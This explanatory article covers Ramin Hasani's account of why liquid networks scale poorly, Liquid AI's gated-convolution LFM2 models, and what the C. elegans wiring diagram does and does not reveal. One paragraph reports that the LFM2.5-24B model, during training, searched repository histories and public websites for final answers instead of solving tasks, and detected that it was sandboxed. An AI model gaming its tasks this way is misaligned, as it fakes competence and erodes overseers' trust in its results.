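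Ramin Hasani explained why liquid networks are hard to scale in *Intelligence on the Edge*, a 2026 interview with The Cognitive Revolution. Modern hardware is fast because it performs many multiplications at once, but a liquid network's steps must be computed in order because each depends nonlinearly on the one before. Hasani said the computation can grow by up to the cube of the network's size. The closed-form version removes the solver and raises the practical limit from hundreds of neurons to hundreds of thousands or perhaps a few million, but its steps still have to run one after another.

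Hasani concluded from this that the larger any neural network is, the less structure its designers should build in. In Hasani's view, special gates and feedback loops help small models on particular tasks, but plain matrix multiplication works better at the scale of trillions of parameters. The structure left out of larger models includes the terms that made a liquid neuron readable. In 2020, AIhub's *New sparse RNN architecture applied to autonomous vehicle control* quoted Hasani as saying that the driving network's interpretability was "impossible for larger deep learning models".

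Liquid AI, the company that Hasani, Lechner, Rus and others founded, followed this reasoning. Instead of enlarging the LTC, it built a program that searches for architectures by testing them on real devices and about 100 tasks. According to The Cognitive Revolution, the search settled on gated short convolutions for 70 to 80 per cent of the network and attention for most of the rest. The LFM2 models, which the company introduced in 2025, use this combination. In simplified form, a gated short convolution computes

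$$y_t = c_t\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} w_k\,b_{t-k}\,x_{t-k}$$

Here $x_t$ is the input at position $t$ in a text, $w_k$ are fixed weights, and the gates $b$ and $c$ are numbers the layer computes from its input. The sum covers only the last $K$ positions. The gates let the input affect how the layer responds, as in liquid networks. But the layer has no differential equation, leak or time constant, so the LTC theorems do not apply to it.

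A short convolution has the useful property that an input stops affecting its output after $K$ positions. The model as a whole lacks this property because its attention layers let each position draw on any earlier one within its context.

The company's largest model in this line keeps the same design. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-24B-A2B* (2026), from October, describes 40 layers that combine gated short convolutions with grouped-query attention, a memory-saving form of attention. The model has 24 billion parameters, more than 20 million times as many as the 19 driving neurons have. About 2 billion are active for each piece of text, and the context is 131,072 tokens.

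During one stage of training, the model searched for final answers in the version history of code repositories and on public websites instead of solving the tasks. It also detected that it was running in a sandbox, an isolated test environment. Liquid AI called this more surprising and suggested that similar patterns in the training data might explain it. The company tightened its sandboxes in response. Its engineers learned of this behaviour by observing the model, even though they knew all of its equations.

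### The worm

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, inspired liquid networks. Hasani told The Cognitive Revolution that when the work began in 2015, the worm was the only animal whose whole nervous system scientists had mapped. Its neurons also mostly produce smooth signals instead of spikes, which suits the methods used to train artificial networks.

The worm is a natural test of how much a complete wiring diagram reveals. In 2017 Yan and co-authors had some success using the diagram and control theory to predict which neurons the worm needs in order to move. They correctly predicted a role for PDB, a neuron whose function was unknown. When they destroyed it with a laser, the worm's large body bends changed.

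Predicting how signals travel has proved harder. In 2023 Randi and co-authors stimulated neurons in the worm's head one at a time and recorded the responses of the others, covering more than 23,000 pairs. The results differed from predictions based on the anatomy. One reason is that neurons also release molecules that reach other neurons without passing through a synapse, which a wiring diagram doesn't show.

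Hasani's thesis gives another reason why a map is not enough. It keeps the wiring of the circuit that makes the worm back away when someone taps its dish, but trains the connection strengths for standard control tasks, including one on a real robot. The same wiring can therefore produce a reflex in a worm or steer a machine, depending on numbers that the map leaves out. Engineers have all of those numbers for a liquid network and can simulate it as often as they like, which no biologist can yet do for the worm.
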